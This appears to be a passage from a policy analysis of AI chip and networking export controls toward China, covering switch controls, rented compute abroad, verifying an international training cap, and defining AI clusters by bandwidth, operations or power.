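Chinese companies could also make switches for H200s. Connecting a million H200s in groups of 8,192 would take about 23,000 switches of 51.2 Tb/s, or 78,000 of the 25.6 Tb/s kind that a Chinese foundry could probably make. If one chip in five worked, those 78,000 switches would take about 6,000 advanced wafers, enough to cut noticeably into China's production of accelerators. But buyers would use many of the H200s for inference and could reuse switches they already own, so they would need far fewer new ones. Controls on switches would therefore make the permitted H200s somewhat less useful for a few years, mainly for training the largest models. Selling fewer H200s would achieve the same thing more reliably.

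The United States could instead allow the sales on condition that buyers connect only a limited number of chips. Tang and Tran warn that any condition on use is hard to check inside China, where buyers can move chips after import and hide behind shell companies.

Switch controls would also do nothing about rented computing. A Chinese company that rents a cluster in Malaysia can use its accelerators and network without either entering China. The November 2026 rule addresses this through chip controls. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

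### Limiting training but allowing inference

The case for networking controls is strongest in an agreement between states, because chip controls alone can't separate training from inference. The same accelerators do both, so limiting chips would restrict a country's AI services along with its training. A cap on traffic between pods would leave most of those services running.

The cap would work only on accelerators that inspectors had already found. If OpenAI had kept 1% of its end-2025 computing outside the declared sites, it would have hidden about 17,000 H100 equivalents, more than eight times the number of GPUs in DeepSeek's cluster. Inspectors would need chip production and sales records to notice that so many were missing. Switch records could serve as a second check, since a hidden cluster also needs a network, but a few hundred missing switches would be easier to explain than missing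 chips, because they could be described as spares or web equipment.

The agreement would also need a low limit on the size of uninspected sites. Scher and Thiergart think that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Members of an expert group quoted by Tang and Tran said that if a developer can split a job between ten rented clusters, a monitoring threshold has to be about ten times lower than the job itself. Lower thresholds would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

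Negotiators would then have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts as training. If it doesn't, developers could keep improving existing models for years. If it does, a traffic cap would not be enough, and inspectors would also need to check which weights each pod was running and how often they changed. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about pretraining but acknowledged that future agreements might have to cover post-training or inference.

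Chip export controls could make such an agreement easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart note that these controls concentrate AI computing in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Replacing chip controls with networking controls would have the opposite effect.

### When "AI chip" is hard to define

The case for networking controls could become stronger if accelerators became so varied that no single definition covered them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic already runs its work on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs. Its software chooses which chips to use for each job, which the company says took years of investment. This shows that a large developer can manage several kinds of accelerator, but all four perform conventional arithmetic that TPP can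 measure. A chip that computes with light or analogue currents might not have a meaningful TPP.

A government could then try to define the cluster instead of the chip. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did part of this in 2023. As Ansari describes, it required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gb/s of networking bandwidth. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s running at their peak 8-bit speed. The bandwidth threshold helped to identify machines that formed one system, but only the operations threshold measured the system's size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

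Electrical power could replace the arithmetic test, because a data centre uses a lot of power whatever chips it contains. The servers for 8,192 accelerators draw about 10 megawatts. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use for finding large sites, though it can't by itself distinguish AI from climate simulation or other scientific computing. A fast network connecting most of the machines would rule out much ordinary web hosting, but not supercomputers.

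Networks would probably become more varied along with the accelerators. TPUs have switches built in, Trainium2 systems use fixed cables, and future designs may put optical links inside the chip package, so a rule that covered only packet switches would miss some of the most capable systems. A limit on the total bandwidth of a chip's ports would cover all of them, and the January 2026 rule already requires exporters to declare that figure for accelerators they sell to China. But such a limit would be another control on chips, and designers could respond as NVIDIA did with the H800, by slowing the links while keeping the chip's arithmetic speed.
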